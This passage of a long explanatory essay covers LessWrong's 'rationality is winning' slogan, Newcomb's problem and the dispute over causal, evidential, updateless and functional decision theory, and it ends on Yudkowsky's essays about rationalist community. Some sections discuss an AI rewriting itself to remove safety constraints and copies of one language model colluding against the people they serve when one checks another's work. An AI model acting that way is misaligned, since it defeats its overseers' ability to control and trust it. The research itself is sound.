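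Greene sets three conditions for a fair test. People must have accurate beliefs and unlimited ability to calculate, and their decision theory must affect their reward only through what it leads them to do. A demon who kills causal decision theorists proves nothing about their theory, just as a trial in which someone poisons the treated patients proves nothing about the drug. Newcomb's problem is fair by this standard because Omega responds to predicted choices. Greene therefore agrees with Yudkowsky that the predictor does not reward irrationality. He thinks people who judge rationality by the effects of single acts should accept that, on their view, rational agents end up poorer, and not blame the predictor.

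Greene's case for starting from results also draws on the economist Thomas Schelling. In Schelling's example, two people in separate rooms each say "heads" or "tails", and both win a prize if they match. Standard game theory gives them no reason to prefer either word, so they should choose at random and win half the time. In practice a large majority say "heads", so they win much more often. Schelling thought the rule that works best is rational because it works best, even if nobody can derive it from axioms.

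Evidential decision theory doesn't always win either. If both of Omega's boxes are transparent, so that the person can see whether the million is there before she chooses, evidential decision theorists take both boxes, as causal ones do. Omega predicts this and leaves them with $1,000. *Poor one-boxers* describes a case in which evidential decision theorists do worse than causal ones. Each person in an endless line of identical people receives a starting sum and then faces a small Newcomb problem, with $10 in one box and up to $100 in the other. The starting sum is $1,000 if the previous person took both boxes, and $100 otherwise. In a line of two-boxers, each person ends up with at least $1,010, compared with at most $200 in a line of one-boxers.

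That case counts against always taking one box, but not against Yudkowsky's standard. Someone who chose the way of deciding that leaves its users richest would take both boxes there and only one with Omega.

Greene found none of the earlier success-first theories fully satisfactory. The philosopher Edward McClennen wanted agents to keep their earlier resolutions, but someone who first hears of the prediction when the boxes are in front of her has had no chance to make one. Christopher Meacham proposed that agents act as they would have committed themselves to act before they had any evidence. But an agent without evidence doesn't know whether the prediction has already happened, and the best plan depends on how likely that is. Greene also suspects that no theory does best in every fair experiment.

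Greene also concedes that if Omega made its prediction before the person was born, the experiment no longer tests her rationality, because the theory she adopts can't have caused the prediction. This separates him from Yudkowsky, whose instruction to pay attention to the money would still apply because one-boxers would still leave richer. Yudkowsky therefore needs a justification that doesn't depend on cause and effect.

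### How much guidance "winning" gives

Jesse Clifton and Anthony DiGiovanni, two AI safety researchers, object to the standard on different grounds. They had often heard people in the community settle questions about belief and choice by asking which approach wins. They distinguish four things this could mean and argue that none of them gives much guidance.

Winning could mean avoiding plans that are certain to do worse than some alternative. This only requires a person to act as if she had some consistent set of probabilities, and many very different sets are consistent.

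Winning could mean doing well in the long run. Certain learning methods provably approach the best possible performance, but the proofs assume that the learner sees her results and can always try again. Nobody directly observes whether a decision made today prevented a catastrophe decades later, and some mistakes are permanent.

People could also use "winning" to mean that a method has worked so far. Clifton and DiGiovanni reply that a good record is useful only if there is reason to think the same causes will operate in the new case. Trusting one's gut may work well for judging people and badly for picking stocks. Deciding which record is relevant requires beliefs about how the world works, and not all of those beliefs can come from the record.

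Finally, people sometimes say a theory loses because it leads to behaviour that seems wrong to them. Clifton and DiGiovanni answer that this judges the theory by intuition rather than results. They conclude that everyone needs some principles that success alone can't justify, such as Occam's razor, the preference for simpler hypotheses.

Their argument is weaker against Yudkowsky's use of Newcomb's problem than against the slogan's wider use. The puzzle specifies the payoffs and Omega's record, so people who agree on what to vary in the experiment can calculate who gets richer. His rule is also mostly negative, since it tells people to drop a method that reliably loses but not which method to adopt. But people can apply the rule only where someone can observe the losses, so it helps very little with AI risk.

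### What philosophers and rationalists choose

PhilPapers, an online index of philosophy, asked professional philosophers about Newcomb's problem in 2009 and 2020, and LessWrong asked its readers in 2012. The raw percentages are hard to compare because the 2009 figures count as "other" the philosophers who skipped the question or did not know the problem, while PhilPapers' *Survey Results* for 2020 leaves out 714 such people. So the last column below gives the share of one-boxers among those who picked a side. The 2020 figures for decision theorists come from *2020 PhilPapers Survey Results*, a post on LessWrong.

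| Group | People | One box | Two boxes | One-boxers among those who picked a side |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LessWrong readers, 2012 | 1,183 | 61% | 7% | 90% |
| Philosophers, 2009 | 931 | 21% | 31% | 40% |
| Philosophers, 2020 | 1,071 | 31% | 39% | 44% |
| Decision theorists, 2009 | 31 | 26% | 61% | 30% |
| Decision theorists, 2020 | 48 | 21% | 73% | 22% |

Philosophers seem to have moved slightly towards one box between 2009 and 2020, but the 2020 survey covered a much broader group. Among its 470 respondents from departments like those surveyed in 2009, 28% chose one box and 43% chose two. One-boxers were therefore 39% of those who chose either option, almost the same share as in 2009. The samples of decision theorists are small. Even if the 48 decision theorists were a random sample, the true share of two-boxers could be from about 59% to 83%.

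LessWrong readers clearly favour one-boxing more than philosophers do, and the gap with specialists is even larger. This may be partly because people outside philosophy favour one-boxing more. In 1974, after Martin Gardner discussed the problem in *Scientific American*, 652 readers sent in answers and 74% chose one box. *A survey of polls on Newcomb’s problem* summarises a wider collection by the researchers Caspar Oesterheld and Johannes Treutlein, in which polls of non-philosophers mostly leaned towards one box, though the largest polls were closest to an even split.

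The summary leaves open whether LessWrong persuades its readers to take one box or attracts people who already would. One reader provided some evidence of persuasion, reporting that Yudkowsky's example of a daughter who needs a serum from the boxes had helped change their mind. Among philosophers, atheists lean towards two boxes and theists towards one, so one might expect a site where three quarters of respondents were non-spiritual atheists to lean towards two boxes instead. But LessWrong readers also differ from philosophers in age and profession, and no survey recorded what they thought before they found the site.

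Joyce recommends taking both boxes even though he accepts that the predictor is reliable and that one-boxers end up richer. Some LessWrong commenters guessed that two-boxers don't believe in Omega and hope to fool it, which may be true of some people but doesn't explain specialists like Joyce. Most specialists two-box, which is evidence that the causal argument is stronger than it looks to a newcomer, although people who find CDT convincing may also be more likely to make a career of decision theory. The 90% support for one-boxing on LessWrong is weaker evidence than it seems, because so many of those readers learned about the problem from the same essays.

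### Results as the measure of the teaching

The slogan that rationality is winning affected far more people than Newcomb's problem did. If rationality is whatever systematically wins, a course in it has to help students get more of what they want, in work, health, friendships or whatever else they care about, as well as correct their answers to questions like the one about Linda the bank teller. By that standard, a teacher has failed if students can recite every known bias but their lives are no better.

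Raw results can't show whether any training passes that test. The average respondent to LessWrong's 2012 survey was 28 years old, and 41% were students, so their incomes would show little about their reasoning. Under Yudkowsky's rule about envy, the fair comparison is whether trained people make decisions that leave them better off than untrained people with the same talents, money and luck.

Yudkowsky also gave teachers a way to avoid the test. In a 2009 post, he told people who keep losing to suspect their own methods, but he also wrote that in such cases the person has failed to grasp the art of rationality, and the art itself has not failed. A teacher who believed this could blame every bad result on the student. In 2008 he had been stricter, and was willing to give up even Bayes' theorem if it reliably lost. To apply that standard to the teaching, someone would have to decide in advance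 how many disappointed students would count as evidence against the lessons.

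## Decision theory as a design question for safe AI

A person whose decisions keep turning out badly can change how she makes them. The Singularity Institute's researchers expected a capable enough AI to do the same by editing its own code, and they studied decision theory partly to find out what changes the AI would make.

An AI that can rewrite itself can replace the rule its designers gave it for making choices. It will judge any replacement by its current rule. If another rule scores higher, it will switch, and what the designers knew about the old rule may no longer apply. A rule is reflectively stable if an agent that follows it would choose to keep it. Designers who want to predict what an AI will do after many rewrites therefore need to know which rules are stable. LessWrong's *Updateless Decision Theory* adds that an AI has an incentive to modify itself if it would decide a case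 one way in advance and another way when the case arises, and that self-modification is inherently risky.

This question belongs to agent foundations, the mathematical study of idealised reasoning and choice, meant to help people design safe AI. The institute worked on it for years before turning from research to advocacy.

### A rewrite on Monday night

In one version of Newcomb's problem, an AI uses causal decision theory (CDT) and values only money. On Monday, it learns that a predictor will read its code on Tuesday morning, predict its choice, and fill the boxes accordingly. The AI will choose at noon. The predictor is right 99% of the time. The AI can leave its code alone or add an instruction to take only the opaque box.

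Without the instruction, the AI would take both boxes at noon and could expect $11,000, compared with $990,000 if it had the instruction. The predictor will read the code on Tuesday, so editing it on Monday causes the predictor to fill the box. The edit is therefore worth $979,000 by CDT's own standard.

A sensible AI would adopt one general rule for all future cases in which someone predicts its behaviour from its code as it stands after Monday, rather than write a separate instruction for each puzzle. The rule would not cover a predictor who copied the code on Sunday and will use that copy to fill some boxes on Wednesday. Monday's edit can't change the copy, so the AI expects to gain $1,000 by taking both boxes that day, and it writes the new code to do so. If somebody duplicated the whole AI on Sunday and the two can't communicate, the AI running the new code will also betray its duplicate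 whenever it expects to gain by doing so.

*Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2015) is one paper that makes this argument. CDT is therefore not reflectively stable, and the rule that replaces it, which researchers nicknamed "Son-of-CDT", is an odd hybrid that treats people differently depending on when they looked at the code. Some philosophers who defend CDT, including James Joyce, accept this and hold that such inconsistency over time can be rational.

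Yudkowsky argued that designers should get the AI's decision rule right first, because an AI that repaired its own rule would leave a weakness in it. For example, the AI might have to offer a rival a share of $10, with neither getting anything if the rival refuses. The AI knows the rival will refuse anything below $9.99. It sees no way to cause the rival to change this policy, so it offers $9.99, and it expects any successor it builds to face the same demand. Michael Cohen, another AI researcher, objected that the first superintelligent AI would have no rivals yet and could stop any from appearing. Yudkowsky himself thought CDT might be good enough for a first AI that did one limited task and couldn't freely modify itself. So the case for solving decision theory before building anything was strongest for an AI that people would trust to improve itself without limit.

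### Timeless decision theory

Yudkowsky's own proposal was timeless decision theory (TDT), which he published in 2010 after discussing it on LessWrong. An agent who follows TDT treats her choice as determining the result of a calculation. If a predictor ran the same calculation earlier, it got the same result, so she reasons as if her choice also determines the prediction.

Yudkowsky needed to show that his theory was different from evidential decision theory (EDT), whose followers also take one box in Newcomb's problem. The usual test is the smoking lesion problem, which imagines a world where smoking is harmless, but a lesion makes people love smoking and also gives them cancer. An EDT agent doesn't smoke, because smoking would be evidence that she has the lesion. An agent who follows causal decision theory (CDT) smokes, because abstaining wouldn't remove the lesion. Yudkowsky wanted an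 agent who smokes and also takes one box, but many philosophers thought that nobody could consistently do both.

His argument used two offers to a CDT agent. She can bind herself to take one box before the predictor makes its prediction, and she can bind herself, before the cancer spreads, not to smoke. She accepts the first offer and turns down the second, since only the first makes her better off. Predictors and lesions therefore differ even by CDT's standard, because only a predictor responds to how the agent will decide.

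TDT also has a stability problem. According to *Timeline of decision theory*, Vladimir Nesov, a LessWrong contributor, introduced a case called counterfactual mugging in March 2009. Omega tosses a fair coin. On heads, it asks the agent for $100. On tails, it gives her $10,000, but only if it predicts that she would have paid on heads. The coin has come up heads, and Omega is asking for the $100.

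A TDT agent takes what she has seen into account when she chooses. She knows the coin came up heads, so paying will only cost her $100, and she refuses. But before the toss, being someone who pays had an expected value of 0.5 × $10,000 − 0.5 × $100 = $4,950, so she would have rewritten herself to pay if she could.

### Updateless decision theory

Wei Dai, a programmer and cryptographer, had already proposed a solution. Dai (2009), in *Towards a New Decision Theory*, asked readers to imagine being an AI's decision algorithm, which must return an output given its own source code S and an input X containing all its memories and sensory data. Dai treated the universe as a program that runs S at certain points, perhaps inside a robot and again inside a predictor. The algorithm should find every place where the program runs S on input X and choose the output that gives the best outcome for the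 whole program.

To show how this works, Dai wrote counterfactual mugging as a few lines of computer code. The AI starts with $100. If it pays on heads and Omega predicts perfectly, it ends up with nothing on heads and $10,100 on tails, which averages $5,050. If it refuses, it has $100 either way. Suppose instead that Omega is right with probability p, whatever the AI's policy:

EU(pay) = 0.5 × 0 + 0.5 × (100 + 10,000p)

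EU(refuse) = 0.5 × 100 + 0.5 × (100 + 10,000(1 − p))

Paying is better whenever p is above 0.505.

Dai's theory became known as updateless decision theory (UDT), because the agent doesn't throw out the tails case after seeing heads. In Dai's first version, the agent chose an output for one input at a time. This can fail when two copies receive different inputs and need to act differently from each other, so in 2010 he had the agent choose a complete plan. McAllister (2011), in *Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory*, writes the later rule like this, where f is a plan that assigns an action to every possible input, E is a possible history of the world, and M(f, E) is the probability of that history if the agent follows f:

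EU(f) = Σ M(f, E) × U(E), summed over all histories E

The agent finds the plan with the highest score, looks up what it prescribes for the input she has received, and does that.

The agent still learns from experience. In another of Dai's examples, an AI predicts the colours of balls drawn from an urn with five red and five white ones. The plan with the best average score gives red a 50% chance on the first draw, and 4/9 on the second if the first ball was red, which matches Bayes' theorem. Choosing a plan this way differs from ordinary updating only when the agent's choice in one situation affects what happens in another, as when someone is predicting the agent.

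UDT is reflectively stable almost by definition, since the agent already does whatever she would have committed to at the start. But she must always rely on the beliefs she started with. Dai also left two large gaps. He assumed that a "mathematical intuition subroutine" could estimate the results of calculations too long to run, and that designers could translate human preferences about the world into preferences about programs.

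### Functional decision theory

Yudkowsky and Soares (2017), in *Functional Decision Theory*, presented these ideas to philosophers. Nate Soares was running the institute at the time. Functional decision theory (FDT) was partly an umbrella term for the institute's theories, and its rule is easiest to read next to the one for CDT:

CDT: choose the a that maximises E(V | do(ACT = a), OBS = x)

FDT: choose the a that maximises E(V | do(FDT(P, G, x) = a))

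E is the expected value, V is how much the agent values the outcome, x is what she has observed, P is her probabilities, and G is her map of what depends on what. The "do" instruction sets one item on the map to a chosen value and recalculates only the items that depend on it. A CDT agent sets her own physical act, while an FDT agent sets the output of her decision procedure when it runs on the inputs P, G and x, so anything else that runs or accurately models the procedure changes too.

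Yudkowsky and Soares call this relation subjunctive dependence and explain it with pocket calculators. Two working calculators on opposite sides of the world will both show 7336 for 6288 + 1048, although neither affects the other. If both are pink, that is a coincidence, and one would still be pink if the other were a different colour.

Their opening example is a prisoner's dilemma between an agent and a perfect psychological twin. The two sit in separate rooms and can't communicate, and each must cooperate or defect. The agent's payoffs are:

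| | Twin cooperates | Twin defects |
|---|---|---|
| Agent cooperates | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Agent defects | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

A CDT agent gives some probability q to her twin cooperating, and uses the same q whatever she does herself:

EU(cooperate) = 1,000,000q

EU(defect) = 1,001,000q + 1,000(1 − q) = 1,000,000q + 1,000

Defecting is worth $1,000 more for every q, so she defects. Her twin reasons identically, and they get $1,000 each. An FDT agent sets the output of the procedure that both of them run:

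EU(procedure outputs "cooperate") = $1,000,000

EU(procedure outputs "defect") = $1,000

She and her twin both cooperate. If they choose alike only with probability r, cooperating is worth 1,000,000r and defecting is worth 1,001,000 − 1,000,000r, so she should still cooperate whenever r is above 0.5005. Newcomb's problem has the same threshold, and the philosopher David Lewis argued in 1979 that the two problems have the same structure.

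An EDT agent would cooperate as well. Yudkowsky and Soares used Parfit's hitchhiker as a case where an FDT agent does better than both CDT and EDT agents. A driver finds someone dying in the desert and will take her to the city only if she is going to pay $1,000 on arrival. The driver can't enforce this, but detects lies with 99% accuracy. Once in the city, CDT and EDT agents see no reason to pay. In the desert they already know they won't pay, so they can't honestly promise to, and the driver almost always leaves them there. An FDT agent pays, because the driver's judgement depended on what the agent's decision procedure outputs for the input "I have arrived".

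| Problem | CDT | EDT | FDT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newcomb's problem | Take both boxes | Take one box | Take one box |
| Smoking lesion | Smoke | Don't smoke | Smoke |
| Prisoner's dilemma with a twin | Defect | Cooperate | Cooperate |
| Parfit's hitchhiker, in the city | Don't pay | Don't pay | Pay |

### Supposing that a calculation came out differently

An FDT agent who is going to cooperate has to ask what would happen if her procedure output "defect". But the procedure is a fixed mathematical function that outputs "cooperate" on her inputs, so she is supposing something as impossible as 6288 + 1048 being 7337. She needs to know what else would be different if it were true.

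Yudkowsky and Soares avoid this problem by assuming that G, the agent's map, already shows what depends on the procedure. Statisticians have methods for inferring causes from observation and experiment, but nobody has an equivalent method for working out what depends on a procedure. They call finding one perhaps the largest open problem for their theory. They think the gap is technical, since mathematicians reason comfortably about what would follow if an unproved conjecture were false, even though it may be necessarily true, and ordinary people can tell when others are predicting them.

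Wolfgang Schwarz, a philosopher who works on decision theory, reviewed the paper for a journal, which rejected it. He published his objections in *On Functional Decision Theory* (Schwarz 2018). Mathematicians usually suppose something false in order to derive a contradiction, and anything follows from a contradiction. Supposing that FDT leads to taking both boxes would then imply that the opaque box is empty, but also that it contains a million dollars, and even that it contains a round square. The agent needs some way to stop before reaching those conclusions. Schwarz couldn't see why Yudkowsky and Soares wanted an impossible supposition, since an agent could instead suppose that she is the kind of agent who takes both boxes, which is false but possible.

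William MacAskill, an Oxford philosopher and a founder of effective altruism, had argued earlier, in *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* (2019), that there is no fact about whether a predictor ran the agent's procedure. He concluded that FDT gives no definite answer even in Newcomb's problem. He compares this to a foreign calculator that shows a minus sign wherever an ordinary one shows none, and the reverse. The two machines are doing the same calculation if the sign means "positive" in that country, and different ones if it means "negative". MacAskill thinks the physical facts don't determine which calculation the foreign machine is doing.

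Abram Demski, who worked on agent foundations at the institute, replied to MacAskill. He agreed that the problem was serious and said it would seem damning if another theory could avoid it, but he doubted that any could. An AI that can prove facts about programs may be able to prove what it is about to do, because it is a program itself. Whichever theory it uses, it then has to consider alternatives that it knows are impossible. CDT also needs someone to specify what causes what. A robot playing against an exact copy of itself might find it easier to learn that it controls both robots than to learn that they are separate machines. These arguments suggest that the problem is general to agents made of code, but they leave FDT without a complete definition.

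### A blackmailer and a bomb

Schwarz also thinks FDT gives the wrong answers in cases where its recommendations are clear. Suppose you have done something that would ruin you if it came out, and a blackmailer demands a single payment of $1. The blackmailer is extremely good at predicting who will pay, and you will never be in such a situation again. An FDT agent refuses, because people who refuse are rarely blackmailed. Schwarz calls this insane, because you are already being blackmailed and can't choose not to be.

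The more ruin costs, the more accurate the blackmailer must be for refusing to be the better policy. If the predictions are wrong with probability e and ruin costs R dollars, someone who always refuses loses eR dollars on average, and someone who always pays loses 1 − e dollars. If ruin costs a million dollars, refusing is better only if the blackmailer is wrong less than about once in a million cases. A real blackmailer makes many more mistakes than that, so an FDT agent would hand over the dollar.

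MacAskill's example, Bomb, is starker. You must take one of two open boxes. The left box contains a bomb that will burn you slowly to death if you take it, and the right box costs $100 to take. A predictor who died long ago simulated you, and put the bomb in the left box only if the simulation took the right one. The predictor left a note saying it expected you to take the right box. Such predictions fail once in a trillion trillion cases, and you are the last person in the universe, so nobody will ever learn what you did. An FDT agent takes the left box and burns to death. MacAskill thinks that any acceptable theory must respect a principle he calls Guaranteed Payoffs, under which someone who knows exactly what each option will bring should take the best one.

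Demski answered that MacAskill was judging a bet after seeing it lose. Someone whose policy is to take the left box saves $100 in all but one case in a trillion trillion. Before the prediction is made, this policy is better unless burning to death is worse than losing 10²⁶ dollars. Demski thinks a decision problem should include how people come to face it, and that theories should be judged on the whole problem.

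This reply explains why an agent might want to have been someone who goes left, but it doesn't give the person looking at the bomb a reason to care about the cases in which she never saw one. One commenter on MacAskill's essay attributed the difficulty to selfishness. If the simulation also sees a bomb, someone who sees a bomb might be the simulation, which loses nothing by going left. A person who cares only about herself would still go right, in case she is real. UDT doesn't allow for that kind of selfishness, because the agent values whole histories of the world and not what happens to "me" within them. The commenter considered this a problem for a theory of human choice, but not for AI, since designers have no reason to make an AI selfish in that way.

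MacAskill also pointed out that most predictors don't simulate anyone. If Scots tend to take one box and the English tend to take both, a predictor might only check where people come from. That predictor doesn't run the agent's decision procedure, so an FDT agent would apparently take both boxes, as a CDT agent would. But people who favour taking one box don't usually care how the predictor works. Demski was willing to accept taking both boxes against such crude methods, so FDT agents would not always leave Newcomb's problem richer.

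Schwarz and MacAskill doubt that the success of FDT agents proves much. Once blackmail has begun, a CDT agent does better. An FDT agent does better over a lifetime in which other people can foresee her choices, but she would do worse in a world where someone punished agents for following FDT. Yudkowsky and Soares exclude that world as unfair, as Greene did with his murderous demon, but they do not precisely define a fair problem. Schwarz thinks their idea of fairness is tailored to FDT.

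Schwarz would instead build an agent that follows causal decision theory (CDT) but has different values. If each twin in a prisoner's dilemma cares as much about the other's money as about her own, she counts their combined payoff. Cooperating then yields $2,000,000 if the other cooperates and $1,001,000 if the other defects, while defecting yields $1,001,000 and $2,000, so a CDT agent with those values cooperates. A CDT agent with enough pride refuses blackmail. Schwarz admits that his agent would still take both of Newcomb's boxes, but says that this situation practically never arises in a world like ours. That reply is reasonable for humans but less convincing for software, because other people can copy a program and run it to see what it will do.

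MacAskill proposes keeping CDT for judging acts and asking separately which character or rule has the best effects. This lets him say that paying the blackmailer is the right act, even though it is best to be known as someone who never pays. Demski replies that separating these levels clarifies the case for FDT but doesn't defeat it, because the best way of deciding should follow the best policy, and the best policy should pick the best acts.

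*Cheating Death in Damascus* (Levinstein and Soares, 2020) defended FDT in *The Journal of Philosophy*, a leading philosophy journal, but the argument has hardly moved. In June 2026 the blogger Bentham's Bulldog published another long attack, *Functional Decision Theory: Not Even Wrong, Also Wrong*. A post from the following month, *Reframing LessWrong style decision theory as commitment*, describes the two sides as stuck, each with intuitions it won't give up. It suggests treating the payment in a case like Parfit's hitchhiker as cooperation with one's past self, a separate consideration from decision theory. This would give the same recommendations and might make them easier to accept, but a philosopher who would take the right-hand box in Bomb could still ask why she should die to cooperate with her past self.

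### A blueprint, a way to think more clearly, or a distraction

Dai's 2009 post reads like the beginning of a specification for an AI, and critics often read the whole programme that way. MacAskill ended his essay by saying that if the question is what to code into an AI, the answer will be far messier than CDT, EDT or FDT and will depend on the AI's computing power and surroundings.

Rob Bensinger, who worked at the institute, said the researchers studied these puzzles because the puzzles exposed gaps in people's understanding of good reasoning, not to make sure that future AI systems followed the right decision theory. Someone who knew no probability theory might build, by trial and error, a machine that handles uncertainty well, but would struggle to predict which designs were promising or to trace a fault to its cause. Similarly, working out the law of gravity is different from building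 a rocket, but knowing the law first helps a great deal.

Dai (2019) is more pessimistic. In *On the purposes of decision theory research*, he doubts that humans can solve decision theory definitively in the foreseeable future. Researchers have no formal definition of a flaw in a decision theory, so they can't be sure they have found every one. He concludes that an AI will have to be able to find and fix such flaws itself. He compares this to factoring a huge number, where it is better to look for a method than to guess the factors. For Dai, the method would be an understanding of how people make progress in philosophy. Yudkowsky had argued against relying on an AI in this way in 2012, writing that if designers don't know how to solve a philosophical problem, they have little reason to trust that their program will output the correct answer.

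Other safety researchers thought the work was unlikely to matter in time. One found Bensinger's explanation sensible but expected the first powerful systems to come from messy machine learning. He saw little use for UDT in understanding AlphaGo, the program that beat the best human Go players, and expected the same of its successors. Another researcher replied that probability theory, game theory and CDT are very relevant to understanding how to build game-playing systems such as AlphaZero, AlphaGo's successor. That is true, but a move in Go has the same value under CDT and FDT, so the example supports learning the older theories and gives little reason to study FDT.

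The objection has become stronger since then. The leading AI systems are language models, which developers train on huge amounts of text and then on tasks. No engineer writes a decision rule into them, so there is no place to put FDT even if it is correct. This weakens Bensinger's argument less than it weakens the case for a blueprint, because people still need concepts for describing what a trained system is doing. But his argument makes the research hard to evaluate, because researchers could test whether a blueprint works, but nobody has said how much less confused they should have become by now.

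### When one agent can trust the next

Demski has continued to work on the original question about self-modification. *Seeking Collaborators* (Demski 2024) describes the search for "tiling" results, which show that if an agent and its successor both have some property, such as a safety constraint, the agent will not remove it. Demski argues that an AI that would remove its safety constraints if it could is effectively fighting its makers, so even if nobody plans to let an AI modify itself, it is wise to look for constraints that it would keep. The same mathematics might show when people can justifiably trust an AI, and whether an AI would leave human decisions alone.

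Early work on tiling used formal proof and ran into what LessWrong's *Tiling Agents* calls the Löbian obstacle. Suppose an AI accepts a successor only if it can prove that everything the successor does will be safe. The successor will also act on proofs, so the AI needs to know that whatever the successor proves is true. If both use the same axioms, the AI has to trust its own proofs in general. Löb's theorem rules this out. A consistent system of this kind can prove "if I can prove S, then S is true" only for statements S that it can already prove. The AI could trust a successor with weaker axioms, but then each generation could prove less than the one before. In *Working through a small tiling result*, Payor (2025) takes a simple program that accepts provably safe successors, shows how it fails to prove itself safe, and makes a small change that lets it trust itself.

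Demski has lost interest in proofs of this kind and now looks for results that hold with high probability. He starts from logical induction, a method the institute developed for assigning probabilities to mathematical statements that nobody has yet proved or refuted. This method suits a realistic agent, which can't calculate in detail what a smarter successor will do. But it fits badly with UDT. An updateless agent judges everything by its earliest beliefs, and a logical inductor's earliest beliefs are its worst because it starts out knowing almost nothing about mathematics.

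By January 2026 Demski had published two papers on the subject. He explains in *Understanding Trust: Project Update* (2026) that the first treated self-modification as a special kind of action whose effects the agent knows for certain, while the second allowed any action to disrupt the agent's own reasoning with some probability. The second approach is more realistic, since an AI could damage itself by accident, but he calls the paper only an incremental improvement. According to *Abram Demski*, a profile from the MATS training programme for AI safety researchers, he now wants to know when a logical inductor representing the progress of human science and philosophy should trust another representing the progress of AI.

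Few people are working on this. In 2024 Demski knew of nobody else from the earlier research who was still doing so, although he taught four newcomers in 2025. He said the research was far from producing advice for engineers that wasn't already obvious. He hopes it will eventually produce useful advice for people who build language models, and he has been trying to guess what that advice would be.

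### How language models answer

Researchers can also test trained systems on these puzzles directly. In 2024 Caspar Oesterheld and several colleagues wrote a set of questions about Newcomb-like problems and gave them to models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and other developers. Some questions had an answer that every decision theorist would accept, and these measured how well a model could reason about such problems. Other questions were ones on which causal and evidential decision theorists would disagree, and these showed which theory a model leaned toward.

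The models differed considerably in which decision theory they favoured, but each was fairly consistent across question types. Those that did better on the questions with agreed answers also tended to favour EDT. This may mean that better reasoners tend to accept the evidential argument. It may also reflect the models' training data, which probably included much argument about Newcomb's problem from sites such as LessWrong. Newer models have since replaced all those in the study, and a model that favours taking one box in a written puzzle might still act differently in a real task.

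The prisoner's dilemma with a twin is the case most likely to matter in practice. A developer can run thousands of copies of one model, and two companies may use the same model to negotiate with each other. If both copies follow causal decision theory (CDT), they may miss deals that would benefit both companies. If they cooperate because they recognise each other, they could also work together against the people they are supposed to serve, for example when one copy is assigned to check another's work.

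## Was the aim a craft to study or a community to build?

Yudkowsky was trying to get real people to cooperate while contributors to LessWrong were working out how two copies of an ideal agent could. In March and April 2009 he wrote 31 essays, the last of the Sequences, about developing an art of reasoning and a community to practise it. In *The Craft and the Community*, his guide to the series of that name, he described the essays as action items and warnings for anyone who took up the job later, and said they were not a complete recipe.

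About a dozen of the essays are about learning, teaching and testing the skills. Roughly seventeen are about groups, charity and joint action, and the last two look back on the whole effort. The community gets more space than the craft, though that may only mean that Yudkowsky found the community harder.

### An art with no dojos

Yudkowsky opened the series with a thought experiment. In *Raising the Sanity Waterline*, he asked what a teacher could tell students that would lead them to give up religion, without mentioning religion even in an example. Someone would survey the students five years later and compare them with a control group. His suggested syllabus included the rules of probability, the pressure to conform, and how to tell a real explanation from one that merely stops people asking questions. Yudkowsky, an atheist, compared religion to a dead canary in a coal mine. He saw it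 as a sign of poor reasoning, which would remain if religion alone were removed. He thought the missing skills were basic enough to teach in one undergraduate course, yet some Nobel laureates evidently lacked them.

One of the laureates he named was the religious game theorist Robert Aumann. Aumann is an awkward choice because he proved the theorem behind Hanson's claim that perfectly rational people could not agree to disagree, so he certainly understood evidence in the technical sense. If Yudkowsky was right about religion, Aumann's case suggests that a person can master the mathematics without applying it to all his beliefs, and another course would not fix that. Also, only loss of faith counts as success in the experiment, so a student who examined her religion carefully and kept it would count as a failure.

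The next day, in *A Sense That More Is Possible*, Yudkowsky asked for something much more ambitious than a course, an art that would make its students visibly more competent, as training does for a fighter. He thought rationalists, himself included, had practised reasoning less systematically than a first-degree black belt practises hitting people. He said he had one well-developed skill, untangling confused questions, and compared the rest of his abilities to a street fighter's rough idea of how to kick or block.

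Psychologists had tested ways of reducing particular biases, but they tended to have people practise for an hour, then test them two weeks later. Yudkowsky imagined something more like assigning half the applicants to one version of a three-month summer programme and half to another, then surveying them all after five years.

He gave three reasons why nobody had developed such an art. Few people felt that one was possible. Success was hard to verify, whereas a fighter can tell when he has hit someone. And rationalists had trouble working in groups.

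Yudkowsky expected trouble if a school of reasoning grew up without good tests. In *Epistemic Viciousness*, he drew on an essay by Gillian Russell about martial arts schools whose students never have real fights. The students can't find out what works, so they trust their teacher and defer to dead masters. Yudkowsky added that the schools had declined as real fights became rare, to the point that videos showed supposed high-ranking black belts being beaten.

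### Why rationalists worked badly in groups

Yudkowsky's evidence that rationalists couldn't cooperate came from fundraising. At the synagogue he attended as a child, the rabbi and treasurer explained the year's expenses, and members called out their pledges from their seats. In *Why Our Kind Can't Cooperate*, he compared this with an online appeal he had run for a nonprofit "that may not be named". The nonprofit was evidently the Singularity Institute, since LessWrong's temporary ban on discussing AI was still in force.

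People on the mailing lists quickly replied with reasons not to give. Some questioned the mission, and others suggested other people the nonprofit could ask. Donations were also arriving, including one of $111.11 with a cheerful note, but none of the donors told the lists. Each donor saw many objections and could easily have thought nobody else was giving.

Yudkowsky thought that cult members hide their doubts, while people in his crowd of atheists, libertarians and programmers hid their agreement, because they showed intelligence by finding flaws. They were also embarrassed by strong feeling, although caring doesn't conflict with probability theory or decision theory. He called someone who has learned only to disagree "half a rationalist", and proposed lessons in both agreeing and disagreeing. Trainees would practise dissent on some days, and on others would wear a uniform and applaud everything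 a speaker said. He knew this would sound like a cult to his readers.

The story is Yudkowsky's account of his own appeal, and he had an interest in hearing fewer objections, some of which may have been correct. He anticipated this reply and answered that supporters should speak up as well as critics. Readers of the lists would then have seen how many people backed the institute, but not whether those people were right to back it.

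He then looked at why people who agree with a project still refuse to join it. *Your Price for Joining* begins with the ultimatum game, the same take-it-or-leave-it split of $10 that he used to show a weakness in causal decision theory. By that theory, a responder should accept even a penny. Real people mostly offer half, and mostly reject offers below 20%. When researchers ran the game with $100 in Indonesia, where the average income was $670 a year, some players turned down $30, about two weeks' wages.

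Yudkowsky accepted that in a two-player game, refusing a bad offer can be a good policy if the other player expects it. But people considering joining a project also demand changes as a condition of helping, and a project with many supporters can't satisfy them all. If 50 people each want 20% of the money, they are asking for ten times as much as there is. He attributed these demands to instincts that suited bands of about 40 people who all knew each other, where one person's objection could change the plan in half an hour. A newcomer who negotiates with one representative of a large project doesn't see the hundred negotiations that came before.

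He proposed that if joining a project would do more good than harm, people shouldn't refuse to help because of a flaw that isn't worth their time to fix. If the flaw is worth their time, he thought they should join and fix it. He made exceptions for bad faith and for leaders who block a competent person from fixing the flaw. He also conceded that unconditional support would leave leaders with no reason to answer to anyone, and that he might be biased because he was usually the one recruiting.

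### A church or a taskforce

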